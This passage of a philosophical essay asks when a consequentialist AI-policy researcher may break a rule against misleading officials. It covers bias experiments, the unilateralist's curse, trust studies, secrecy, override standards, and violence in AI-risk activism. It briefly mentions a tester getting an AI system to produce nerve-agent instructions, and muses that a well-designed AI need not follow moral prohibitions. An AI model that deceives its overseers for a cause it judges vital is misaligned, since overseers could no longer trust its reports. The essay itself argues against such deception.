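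This resembles Hare's worry about cooking, but it leads to stricter rules. It also suggests a reply to philosophers who ask whether you would push one person in front of a train to save five. You could say that no human being can be as certain of the facts as the story requires. Yudkowsky calls this reply a dodge. He says that such choices do arise, and that every legal system has to accept some rate of jailing innocent people in order to catch guilty ones.

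He thinks the prohibitions get their authority only from their results, and describes them as consequentialist reasoning one level up, for beings who know they can't trust their moment-by-moment decisions. He therefore wouldn't require a well-designed AI with accurate estimates to follow them, though its human designers would still have the faults that the prohibitions guard against. He also imagines minds with the opposite fault, which overestimate how much their self-serving acts harm others. Without a rule that the ends don't prohibit the means, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen.

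The evolutionary story is most convincing about power, where the person who breaks the rule also benefits. Yudkowsky extends it to murder and mentions supporting "historical statistics" without giving any. The story gives the researcher less reason to distrust herself, because she would gain little personally from overstating a test result, and natural selection is unlikely to have favored people for improving the prospects of legislation.

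### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Psychologists and economists have studied biased judgment more in disputes about money than in decisions to break moral rules. In one of the clearest experiments, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. They asked each pair to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Participants also guessed what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

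Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew in advance made guesses that were further apart, each person leaning towards their own side, and 28% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their sides after reading. All the participants had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the difference seems to come from reading the evidence as a partisan. The researcher has likewise spent months reading evidence as a supporter of the bill.

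In a later experiment, Babcock and her colleagues asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The researcher could do the same by writing down the best case against overstating her result. This precaution is useful because it would probably lower *f*, but it also weakens the argument for keeping the rule regardless.

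People can also favour themselves by not finding things out. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had participants choose between taking $6 and taking $5. When participants knew that taking $6 would leave somebody else with $1 instead of $5, 74% took $5. In another version, they didn't know which choice was better for the other person but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% never clicked. A 2023 meta-analysis of such experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 participants, found that 40% avoided the information and that being able to avoid it reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Someone calculating the effects of a lie has many similar chances to avoid information, for example by not asking a colleague how later witnesses would suffer.

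These experiments involve small sums and a direct personal gain, so they don't measure how often people misjudge a lie told for the public good. Nobody has good estimates of *p*, *s* and *f* for cases like the researcher's. But the experiments suggest that *f* is unlikely to be negligible for someone who has already taken a side.

Training in ethics may not reduce it much. In *The archangel delusion*, Kucharski (2021) argues that some professional ethicists think so hard about morality that they stop noticing how their own emotions influence them. He cites survey research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that ethics professors behave no better or worse than other people. He also reads their work as showing that ethicists often use philosophical reflection to justify conclusions they had already reached.

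### Bias in favour of keeping the rule

The same evidence can also count against firm rules, because a person who reasons towards what she already wants may want to keep her rule. Kucharski suggests that Kant, his main example, was so convinced that lying is always wrong that he didn't notice the weakness of one of his arguments for that view.

The researcher may have a similar bias. She is proud of her honesty, and her colleagues admire her for it. They would judge her harshly if they caught her lying, even if the lie had done some good, but nobody will blame her if she tells the truth and the bill fails. She would get little personal benefit from lying and might lose much of her self-respect. She may therefore overestimate the harm of a lie and be too quick to call any argument for one a rationalization.

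If so, her calculation will favour lying less often but be more reliable when it does. Suppose she detects only half of the cases in which lying would help, so *s* is 50%, but wrongly favours lying in only 1% of the others. In 1,000 tempting cases, she will then favour lying about 20 times and be right in about half of them. With the original gain of 100 and loss of 20, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is about 0.2. She should trust the calculation, because she reached it against her own inclinations.

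This is a serious objection to the idea that people should distrust every argument for breaking a rule. They need to ask which way they are likely to be biased, which depends on the rule and the person. Someone who would gain power, money or a victory over opponents by breaking her rule has more reason to distrust an argument for doing so than someone who would lose by it and doesn't much want what it would achieve.

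But most people have mixed motives and are poor judges of the mixture. The researcher dislikes lying, but she also wants the bill to pass. People can also flatter themselves by thinking of a lie as a painful sacrifice that only they are brave enough to make. She should give weight to her reluctance only if she has acted on it before, for instance by often turning down chances to exaggerate that would have helped her.

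### The unilateralist's curse

People with no bias may still break a rule too often if many of them have the chance. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take some step alone. The members all want what is best for everyone, and each relies on her own estimate of the step's value. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who overestimates its value enough to take it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few could do little harm, brought some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

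In Bostrom and his colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If each person has a probability *q* of wrongly thinking that a harmful step is worthwhile, the probability that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If the step does 1 unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, one person acting alone will take the step 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

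This matters for the researcher if she is one of ten witnesses who could each exaggerate to help the same bill. Suppose one exaggeration is enough to do all the good or harm, and each witness has the original error rates. When nobody should exaggerate, there is a 65% chance that at least one witness will wrongly decide to. The witnesses would then do better by following their calculations than by keeping the rule only if a justified exaggeration gained more than about 640 units, instead of about 110. The effect is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, as colleagues who read the same papers often do. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the group would be no more likely to go wrong than one person.

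People can sometimes avoid the curse by sharing their information or adjusting their estimates. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often whoever overvalued the goods most, so they bid less than their own estimate. In the same way, someone tempted to act alone should ask what the step would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group. On one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only if the step seems worth at least 1 unit. This reduces from 50% to 9% the chance that somebody takes a step that does 1 unit of harm. A step that does 1 unit of good still goes ahead 94% of the time.

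The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise cautions that whether the curse affects agents depends on how they reason. But few people can do such calculations in real life, so Bostrom and his colleagues also suggest that people defer to laws, customs or a majority vote. They summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, a witness can follow the custom of accurate testimony while believing that an exaggeration would help.

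The curse can also be a reason to act. When a plan needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic person can block it, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. If ten witnesses have to sign a joint statement and one refuses because a minor figure is slightly rounded, her refusal may be the mistake.

Bostrom and his colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept them secret if he had deferred to his peers. The paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support conformity, which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes in reply. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better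 than their failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

The first answer is speculative, but the second seems right. The curse is a reason to be more cautious than one's own estimate suggests, but it has to be weighed against whatever already makes people too cautious. The curse supports a rule of honesty better than a rule of secrecy, because legislators can more easily correct a mistaken belief when witnesses give them accurate information.

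### Why people distrust someone who recalculates

The other main benefit of a firm rule is that people can trust its holder when they expect her to follow it. Suppose that 60% of the researcher's results are strong and 40% are weak. If she always reports them accurately, the committee can take her word for it when she calls a result strong. If she describes half of the weak results as strong because she thinks this will help, only 75% of the results she calls strong will be strong. Once the committee knows how she decides, it will discount everything she says, including the large majority of her reports that are true.

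To do better than discounting everything she says equally, the members would have to work out what she wants, what she believes about the bill, and whether she thinks a lie would help in this case. They can't observe most of this. Her allies have the same problem, because she might deceive them too if she thought it would serve their common cause.

The difficulty gets worse as the stakes rise. If she thinks a law could help prevent human extinction, her listeners know she has a powerful reason to exaggerate. A rule she would drop at high stakes can't reassure them, because that is when she has the most reason to break it and they most need to rely on it.

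### Experiments on trust

Psychologists have tested whether people are wary of those who decide by results. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told American participants how other people had answered moral dilemmas. In the main dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. One person said pushing him was right, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". Another said killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

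The participants then played a trust game with these people, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to send to the other. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the other player decides how much to send back. Sending money makes sense only if the first player expects a fair share back. Everett and his colleagues repeated the experiment with several dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Share sent to someone who opposed the killing | Share sent to someone who endorsed it | Preferred partner |
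|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a footbridge (imaginary money) | 63% | 40% | 80% chose the person who opposed it |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge (real money) | 59% | 40% | 74% chose the person who opposed it |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% | 65% chose the person who opposed it |
| Diverting the trolley towards one worker | 53% | 59% | No significant preference |
| Killing a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to die by torture | 51% | 64% | 59% chose the person who endorsed it |

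Participants who endorsed pushing the man showed no clear preference for a partner who agreed with them, and in one experiment they expected the person who opposed it to send back more money, so participants weren't simply preferring people who shared their view.

But the last two dilemmas show that participants don't trust people just for following rules. When someone could save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track with one worker on it, the difference in trust disappeared. In a larger experiment with 740 participants, 64% preferred the partner who would divert it. In the soldier's case, participants sent more money to the person who endorsed killing him. Everett and colleagues conclude that people trust those who respect others and honour their obligations to them, rather than those who refuse to do certain acts whatever the circumstances. The soldier's case is ambiguous, however,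 because killing him would both prevent suffering and respect his apparent wishes.

If the researcher lied to the committee, she would be using its members as a means to her own ends, much as pushing the man off the footbridge uses his body to stop the trolley. If people respond to lies as they do to the footbridge case, they will trust her more if she refuses to lie even in a good cause. But none of these dilemmas is about lying, so this is an extrapolation.

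FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to replicate the main result, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets (2017), and classes it as successful. Bostyn and Roets also checked whether the trust was deserved. People who rejected the sacrifice cooperated more in a game about contributing to a common pool, but they didn't return more money in the trust game. The participants who trusted them more may therefore have been relying on a signal that is only sometimes accurate.

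Later work has separated two parts of consequentialism, the willingness to harm one person to save many and the commitment to count everyone's well-being equally. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett et al. (2018) ran four studies with 2,086 participants, who consistently distrusted people who endorsed the harm. Participants were also less keen to have an impartial person as a friend or spouse, but they didn't mind impartiality in a political leader. In 2021 Everett and an international team extended this to dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic, with almost 24,000 participants in 22 countries. People again put less trust in leaders who endorsed sacrificing some to benefit others, but more trust in impartial leaders. A consequentialist can therefore be open about caring for everyone equally without losing the public's trust, as long as people believe that she won't sacrifice them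 for others.

None of these experiments includes anyone quite like the researcher, who thinks results are all that matter but won't lie to improve them. In the closest experiment, some of those who endorsed pushing the man said they had found the decision very difficult. Participants judged them less harshly than those who had found it easy, but didn't send them significantly more money. Having qualms about breaking a rule, as Hare recommends, may make someone seem like a better person without making people more willing to rely on her.

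### Acting as if everyone knew

In the 2016 blog post *Integrity for Consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a decision procedure that takes trust into account. He compares the consequences of his options as any consequentialist would, but when he imagines choosing an option, he pretends that choosing it will cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

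The researcher's calculation changes greatly when she does this. She expected the overstated result to be worth 5 units because the committee would believe it. If the members knew that she overstates results in such circumstances, they wouldn't believe it, and she would lose the 5 units as well as her reputation. But the procedure doesn't rule out every lie. Most people would be happy for everyone to know that they would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding.

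Christiano's procedure has an advantage over a list of fixed rules because it explains which exceptions a trustworthy person can make. But it requires pretending something that isn't true, and an act-consequentialist needs a reason to do that. As with resolute choice, much depends on whether other people can tell what she is like. If she testifies often to the same officials, they probably can, because her record will eventually become known. They can learn much less from a single anonymous act, and in that case following the procedure means giving up a gain for a benefit she may never receive.

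### Whether she has to hide her theory

If people distrust those who decide by results, the researcher might do better to keep quiet about her consequentialism. Henry Sidgwick accepted this kind of conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it may be right, on utilitarian principles, to do in secret or recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly. It may also be right to teach some people a morality that one shouldn't teach others. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret, since most people would be worse off for believing it.

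In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. They meant a society in which a utilitarian elite governs a majority who follow simpler rules and may not share its beliefs. Williams objected that the elite was not open with the people it governed. He also thought that two-level theories create the same division within a single person, whose reflective side manages her everyday side as a governor manages a colony.

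Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that consequentialism implies it is sometimes right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, because publicity changes the results. An act that would do good once but great harm as an example may be right only if nobody hears of it. They also use this to explain why people can reasonably disapprove of a right act, since the disapproval may itself have good effects.

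Secrecy of this kind violates the publicity condition, the requirement that a moral theory be taught openly, which Railton rejected. He argues that the condition begs the question, because consequentialists judge every act by its results, including the teaching of a theory, and the condition assumes they shouldn't judge teaching this way. He also answers the worry that a theory without this condition could lead people to manipulate one another. He says no decision procedure can rule this out, because a demon could make people suffer more abuse the more closely everyone followed Kant's categorical imperative.

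Railton's reply convincingly defends the truth of consequentialism, but the researcher wants to know whether people can trust her if she hides her theory. She could stay silent about her views on ethics without breaking her rule, since officials rarely ask witnesses about their moral theories, but denying those views would break it. If officials found out that she had been concealing a willingness to lie, they would have good reason to ignore her testimony.

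If her rule is as firm as she says, she has nothing to hide. She can tell the committee that she judges rules by their results, that people usually misjudge when to make exceptions for good causes, and that she therefore reports her findings accurately even when she thinks an exaggeration would help. Some members may doubt her, but they can compare what she says with her record, especially if it includes findings that hurt her own side. But if she tells the committee that she never misleads officials while privately planning to do so when the stakes are high enough, she is using their trust to deceive them about the rule itself.

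De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument leaves one kind of case in which trust gives a person no reason to be honest. A lie that would certainly stay secret forever couldn't reduce anyone's trust in her. Her reason to be honest would then have to come from the argument from error, which applies first to her estimate that nobody will ever find out. People considering a lie have an obvious motive to believe that, and they can seldom check whether it is true.

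## When critical thinking may override a rule

Hare and Hooker both thought that people should sometimes break good rules. The policy researcher therefore needs to know when she should break her rule against misleading officials. She also needs to recognise when she is breaking it, because people who want to break a rule can usually describe what they are doing as something else.

### Exceptions, conflicts, amendments and overrides

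Suppose the researcher's rule is to give officials any test result they ask for unless it would help somebody build a weapon. A committee member asks exactly how a tester got an AI system to produce instructions for making a nerve agent. The researcher declines to describe the method in public and explains why. She is following her rule, because the exception is part of its wording. A colleague who had read the rule beforehand could have predicted her answer without knowing what she thought of the bill.

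A conflict between two rules is harder to deal with. Suppose an AI company let her test its systems on condition that she kept the results confidential, and she had earlier told a regulator she would report any serious failure she found. One of the company's systems then fails badly, and she has to break one of her rules whatever she does. If she reports the failure, she breaks her promise to the company. If she says nothing, the regulator will assume she has found no failures, and she will have misled a public official. If she withdraws her offer to report failures, the regulator will guess why.

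She amends a rule when she changes it for all future cases. After several hearings, she might notice that decimals confuse legislators and decide to round every percentage to the nearest whole number from then on. She should judge this change by its effects at all the hearings where she would follow it, including those where rounding hurts her own side.

A person overrides a rule when critical thinking leads her to break it in one case and she continues to hold it. Suppose her rule is to report results accurately, but critical thinking leads her to overstate a weak result to help a bill. If she feels bad about it and means to report accurately next time, she has overridden her rule. The rule's wording didn't allow the overstatement, and telling the truth wouldn't have broken any of her other rules. Hare thought that a principle can survive being overridden, because the person doesn't reject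 it when she chooses not to apply it in one case.

However, an apparent override can easily be a change to the rule itself. On Hare's account, if she judges that she ought to overstate this result, she must judge the same about every situation exactly like it. Her judgment leaves the everyday rule unchanged only if it depends on details that are unlikely to recur. But her reasons are that the bill is useful, one of the results is weak, and nobody is likely to find out, and these would apply before most of her hearings. She should therefore assess a policy of lying whenever these reasons apply, which may do harm overall even if this lie would do good.

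### Hare's occasions for critical thinking

Hare thought people need critical thinking to choose their principles, to settle conflicts between them, and to deal with cases so unusual that the principles may not fit. A person who wants to break a rule can use any of these as an excuse, though some more easily than others.

The researcher can choose principles fairly safely if she does it at the right time. McDonough explains that critical thinking usually belongs in a "cool hour", when a person has time to collect the facts. He compares this to tennis players, who react instinctively during a match but study their shots on videotape afterwards. The researcher also has less reason to deceive herself when no hearing is close. A month beforehand, she may not know which bill or result a looser rule would help, but by the night before she does. She can remove much of the temptation by deciding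 that any change to her rules will take effect only after the next hearing.

Conflicts between principles are easier to invent if any worthwhile aim can count as a principle. In Hare's picnic example, a principle about keeping his promise to his children conflicts with one about not bitterly disappointing a friend who wants to be shown around. McDonough cites the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who found it absurd to suppose that anyone has a principle of showing friends around. If such aims do count, the researcher can describe her support for the bill as a principle of protecting the public, and honesty will conflict with that principle whenever a lie would help.

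Hare similarly complained that philosophers who settle conflicts by weighing one intuition against another can always find some prejudice to support their solution if they describe the case in enough detail. He wanted them to use critical thinking instead, but someone who already wants to lie may also slant her critical thinking to justify the lie. She would do better to recognise a conflict only when she held both rules before the case arose and cannot keep both. The confidential test failure meets these conditions, but the weak result doesn't, because she can report it accurately without breaking any other rule.

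The easiest reason to claim for overriding a rule is that the case is unusual, since every situation differs from others in some respect. Hare said that if people can ask whether their principles fit a case of conflict, they can ask it in any case, and that pretending otherwise was "mere intellectual sloth". In *Can the Two-Level Moral Thinking Reconcile the Rivalry of Contextualism and Principled Ethics?*, Wong (2006) asks how extraordinary a case has to be before it calls for critical thinking. Wong also warns that moral feelings strong enough to overcome temptation may stop people from thinking about real exceptions.

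McDonough mentions a case he had heard of, in which a judge should have noticed an exception to a rule. During a sexual assault trial, the judge asked a child how often the abuse had happened. The child said "Millions of times", and the judge immediately dismissed the testimony. Ignoring witnesses who exaggerate is a good rule, because adults who exaggerate are often unreliable. But a child may say "millions" only because she doesn't know how else to describe a large number, so the usual reason for the rule doesn't apply to her.

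The researcher can test her case in the same way, by asking whether the reasons for her rule still apply. She has the rule because people misjudge when a lie would help and because officials need witnesses they can rely on. Neither reason is weaker when a bill is unusually important. The second would not apply if the officials were hunting dissidents, because they would do harm if they could rely on her.

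She still has to decide how far to trust her own critical thinking. Hare thought this was a question of self-knowledge rather than philosophy, but people who overrate their judgment will also overrate it when deciding whether to trust it.

Hare's other remarks don't settle the matter either. McDonough quotes him as saying that people facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level, but also that moral development is "a development toward critical thinking". An experienced person might take the second remark as permission to override her principles more often. Experience is a good reason for confidence only if she has found out how her earlier judgments turned out. Otherwise she doesn't know how good her judgment is, even if she feels sure of it. The researcher, for example, can write down how she expects officials to react to her testimony and later check how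 often she was right.

### A threshold, a presumption or no override

The researcher may have good reason to think critically about a rule, but she still needs a standard for deciding whether to break it. Hooker's exception for preventing disasters sets a threshold. It works well if, for example, an official asks her where a whistleblower is staying and she knows the official means to have him killed. She should lie, and few people would trust her less for it. The danger is obvious, and the lie would probably avert it.

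A threshold works much worse when the disaster is only an estimated risk. Suppose she is willing to mislead officials if this would save at least 1,000 lives. She believes that AI might kill all 8 billion people and that overstating her result would reduce the probability of this by one in a million. The expected saving is 8,000 lives, eight times her threshold, although the lie will almost certainly save nobody.

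She could avoid this by requiring that the disaster be likely if she keeps the rule and much less likely if she breaks it. She would then sometimes pass up a tiny chance of preventing something enormous, which is wrong if expected value determines what is right. But an act-consequentialist could still adopt the requirement as part of her decision procedure, because people are especially bad at estimating tiny probabilities.

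Schauer's alternative, set out in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), is a strong presumption in favour of the rule. A person follows the rule even when it fails to serve its purpose, unless she notices an exceptionally strong reason to break it. She doesn't weigh all the reasons each time, because a quick look should reveal such a reason. A presumption can allow exceptions even when no disaster is at stake. Suppose a dying legislator asks the researcher whether the bill he wrote will pass. She thinks it won't, but nothing depends on his knowing that, and he badly wants to hear that it will. She could tell him it will pass if she held her rule as a strong presumption, but not if she broke it only to prevent disasters.

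The weakness of a presumption is that she has to judge how strong the opposing reasons are, and she may exaggerate them. With a margin of 10 units, she should report the weak result accurately. But if her enthusiasm leads her to value the law at 500 units instead of 100, five percentage points will seem worth 25 units, and the lie will seem to gain 23, which exceeds the margin.

A ratio might protect her better than a fixed margin. If she required the benefits of a lie to be ten times its costs, the original figures of 5 and 2 would fall short. If the danger were a thousand times greater, the damage to later witnesses would be too, so the lie would still fall short. She could still go wrong if she increased the benefits and forgot to increase the costs.

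The strictest standard allows no overrides at all. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky defends rules that people keep even when breaking them seems right, such as never murdering an innocent person who has helped you. He argues that if you think you have found a good reason to do it, you are far more likely to be mistaken than right. This standard works best where justified exceptions are extremely rare and mistakes are terrible. Because it sets no threshold for exceptions, nobody can persuade a person who accepts it that she has reached one.

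Yudkowsky also discusses a case that counts against his example. In 1944, the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and his companions boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them but agreed to let them stay after Haukelid told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning the watchman but decided it might endanger the mission. They sank the ferry, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he says he can't condemn what Haukelid did. If Germany had been close to success, a saboteur with an exceptionless rule might have let it build a bomb that killed many thousands of people.

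Yudkowsky is more confident about a rule against deceiving oneself, because he doesn't know of anyone who has knowingly faced an exception to it. His essay is therefore a better defence of exceptionless rules about a few kinds of act than of exceptionless rules in general. People can hold some rules more strictly than others. Ana needs only a presumption in favour of meeting her friend for coffee, since she gains little by missing it and can easily make amends. The researcher needs a stricter rule, because she would be making an exception for a cause she has worked on for months.

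### Exceptionless rules and risk

Someone with an exceptionless rule also has to decide what to do when an act might break it. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach examines this problem for moral theories with absolute prohibitions. A theory that forbids every act with some chance of violating a prohibition forbids practically everything, because even driving or making a promise might wrong somebody. But if it forbids only acts that are certain to violate one, it rules out almost nothing, because people can hardly ever be certain.

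The researcher faces the same difficulty. Any figure she gives might be wrong, and any sentence might confuse a committee member, so if she must never risk misleading officials, she can't testify at all. But a rule against only those statements that are certain to mislead them would let her overstate her weak result, since the members might see through it.

An obvious compromise is to forbid acts whose chance of violating the rule exceeds a fixed limit, but small risks add up. Suppose her limit is 5%, and each statement she makes has a 1% chance of misleading somebody. She may make any one of these statements, but she may not make six if they count as a single act, because the chance that at least one misleads somebody is about 5.9%. Whether she may give her testimony then depends on whether she thinks of it as one act or several.

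Lee-Stronach proves that this problem extends beyond fixed probabilities. He considers theories on which the permissibility of a risky act depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, not on the alternatives. No such theory can at once cover every act, forbid some acts that merely risk a violation while permitting others, and always treat morally equivalent acts alike. But he argues that other absolutist theories escape the problem, such as one that forbids acts involving more wrongdoing than necessary, given the alternatives. The researcher would then have to choose the testimony least likely to mislead. She would always have a permissible option, but if she could also stay at home, she might have to refuse every invitation to testify.

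A consequentialist whose exceptionless rule sets a fixed limit on exaggeration could get round it by exaggerating ten results slightly instead of one badly, and telling herself that each exaggeration was too small to matter. She can prevent this by deciding in advance to judge her testimony as a whole. Lee-Stronach mentions a similar reply on behalf of defenders of absolute prohibitions, who could insist that there is one correct level at which to describe an act. They need to show that this reply follows from a plausible moral theory and isn't just a convenient device. The consequentialist doesn't, because she can choose the wording of her rule by its effects.

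She could also base the rule on her intentions, and resolve never to say anything to officials in order to make them believe something she thinks is false. She usually knows what she intends, even though she can't be sure what effect her words will have. An honest mistake wouldn't break this rule, but deliberately overstating the result would, even if nobody believed her. She would still need a less strict rule about checking her figures, because careless witnesses can mislead people without meaning to.

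### The permanent exception

Suppose the researcher comes to believe that AI will probably cause human extinction within ten years unless governments act. She can now justify an exception whenever she wants one. She can say that her duty to prevent extinction conflicts with all her other rules, and that every case is unusual because no earlier generation has faced such a danger. Any lie that might help will seem to pass whatever threshold or margin she has set. She may still say she has a rule against misleading officials, and even feel guilty each time she breaks it, but the rule will no longer affect what she does.

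Exceptions for ordinary emergencies are limited because the emergencies end. After Ana has helped at the accident, she goes back to keeping her promises, but the researcher's emergency lasts as long as she holds her belief. That belief gives her the same reason to lie at every hearing, so it can't show that any one hearing is exceptional.

Her exception is therefore an amendment, which allows her to mislead officials whenever this seems to make extinction less likely. She should judge it as one by asking what would happen if she and others with the same belief followed it for ten years. Officials would probably learn to distrust the people most worried about extinction.

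She might reply that the emergency is real and that a long emergency justifies a long exception. Countries at war do suspend many peacetime rules for years. But they also accept some rules made for war, such as the ban on pretending to surrender in order to attack. The people who wrote that ban knew that soldiers might be tempted to break it when their lives, or even their country's survival, were at stake, so a soldier can't justify an exception merely by pointing to high stakes.

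The researcher can treat her belief about extinction in the same way. When she first comes to hold it, she has good reason to reconsider all her rules at a time when she is not under pressure. Once she has done so, the danger is no longer new information, and she needs some further fact about a particular hearing to justify an exception there. This argument assumes only that she already considered the danger when she chose her rules, so it applies even if she is right about extinction.

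Calling her rules exceptionless wouldn't solve the problem, because the same belief could persuade her to abandon them altogether. She needs to be as careful about amending a rule as about overriding it.

### Safeguards

She may still face a case that justifies an exception. She can prepare by writing her exceptions in advance. Alexander's work supports this, since he argued that people may be more reliable when they write a rule than when they apply an exception to it. But she would need to word the exceptions carefully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of adultery, the exception for failing marriages would be harder to misuse if it applied only to couples who had filed for divorce.

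The researcher's exceptions should therefore depend on facts that other people could check. She might allow herself to lie to an official who is looking for someone in order to hurt them, but not to any official whenever "the stakes are high enough". She can't foresee every case, so she will occasionally keep her rule when she should have broken it. If such cases are rare, this may have better consequences than allowing herself a vaguer exception that she would often misuse.

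Another safeguard is to ask somebody else before overriding a rule. Hare didn't propose this, but he did say that people who can't choose their own principles well should rely on the critical thinking of others whom they trust. He also warned that a proposed solution to a moral conflict will always find support if the audience is select enough. The researcher should therefore ask someone with no stake in the bill, rather than a colleague who wants it to pass, and agree beforehand to accept a refusal. If she would rather not ask, that is some evidence that her reasons are weak. But some emergencies leave no time for outside review, and a reviewer who approves a lie and keeps it secret shares responsibility for it.

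She could also refuse to act on any reason she wouldn't be willing to state publicly. This extends Christiano's advice to choose as if everyone would know what kind of person makes that choice. If she said openly that witnesses may exaggerate when a bill is important enough, a lobbyist who thought the bill would ruin the economy could use the same reason to exaggerate on the other side. She might object that he is wrong about the bill, but he thinks the same about her. By contrast, Hare could have announced that people should lie to border guards to save refugees, though he couldn't have told the guards whom he was hiding. The test therefore allows her to keep a particular act secret, as long as she could defend the general practice openly.

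The argument about error also supports preferring reversible acts, although neither Hare nor Hooker proposed reversibility as a test for overriding rules. In the earlier example of 116 apparent exceptions, each mistake caused a loss of 20 units. If she could discover each mistake and repair enough of the damage to reduce that loss to 5 units, breaking the rule would have an expected gain of about 11 units instead of a small loss. She should therefore be more willing to make an exception that she can undo, such as withholding a result for a week while she checks whether it is dangerous to publish. A lie to a committee is harder to undo, because she would have to confess to it, and the members might already have voted.

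One decision at one hearing will seldom make extinction certain, which weakens the objection that keeping the rule is reckless because nobody can reverse extinction. If the bill fails, its supporters can usually introduce it again, and the researcher can return as a witness whom the committee has no reason to distrust.

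## Rules in AI-risk work: violence, honesty, company jobs and protest

Many people who work on AI risk face the researcher's problem themselves. They think AI could kill everyone, so they must decide which rules to keep even if breaking one might make that less likely. Nearly all the prominent ones reject violence, and few would openly defend deceit. They disagree about whether anyone should work for the companies that build the most powerful systems, and about whether campaigners should turn to mass protest or break the law.

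### Violence

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The device set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to court filings, he had written about "impending extinction" from AI. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and attempted arson (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Federal prosecutors have charged him with destroying property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm.

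He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and was having a mental health crisis. In July he was awaiting a preliminary hearing on 19 August, and his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

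Groups that warn about AI quickly condemned the attack. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, also condemned the attack and said that the suspect had no role in the group, though he had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence.

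In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects violence and threats of violence with "no exceptions". He thinks nothing damages a cause more, but says violence would be immoral even if it worked. His rule doesn't cover the force a state uses to enforce its laws. A person can therefore hold it and still support a ban on some kinds of AI, which the police would have to enforce like any other law.

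Some critics don't believe such statements. They argue that anyone who thinks a few companies are likely to kill eight billion people should be willing to use violence to stop them, so a believer who refuses must either be exaggerating the danger or be waiting for a violent plan that would succeed. Mowshowitz describes a version of this charge in which critics hear someone call violence ineffective without also calling it immoral, and conclude that she would use it if she thought it would work. He replies that people talk about effectiveness because it is less obvious than the immorality of violence, which almost everyone already accepts.

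This is a fair defence of people's sincerity, but the critics' argument also has a gap. Even if the danger is as great as the believer thinks, it doesn't follow that violence would reduce it. Several companies are developing these systems, and any of them could replace a dead executive. Violence would also give legislators good reason to stop listening to people who warn about AI. The greater the danger, the more it would matter to lose their attention, just as it would if the researcher misled her committee.

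Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two reasons for never assassinating an elected leader, even a very bad one. The first is that the assassin is probably wrong about the results and may bring chaos or tyranny instead of better government. The second applies even if he is a brilliant forecaster and right about this case. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and every leader has some armed opponent who thinks her policies are disastrous, so the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refuse, including the few who would have been right.

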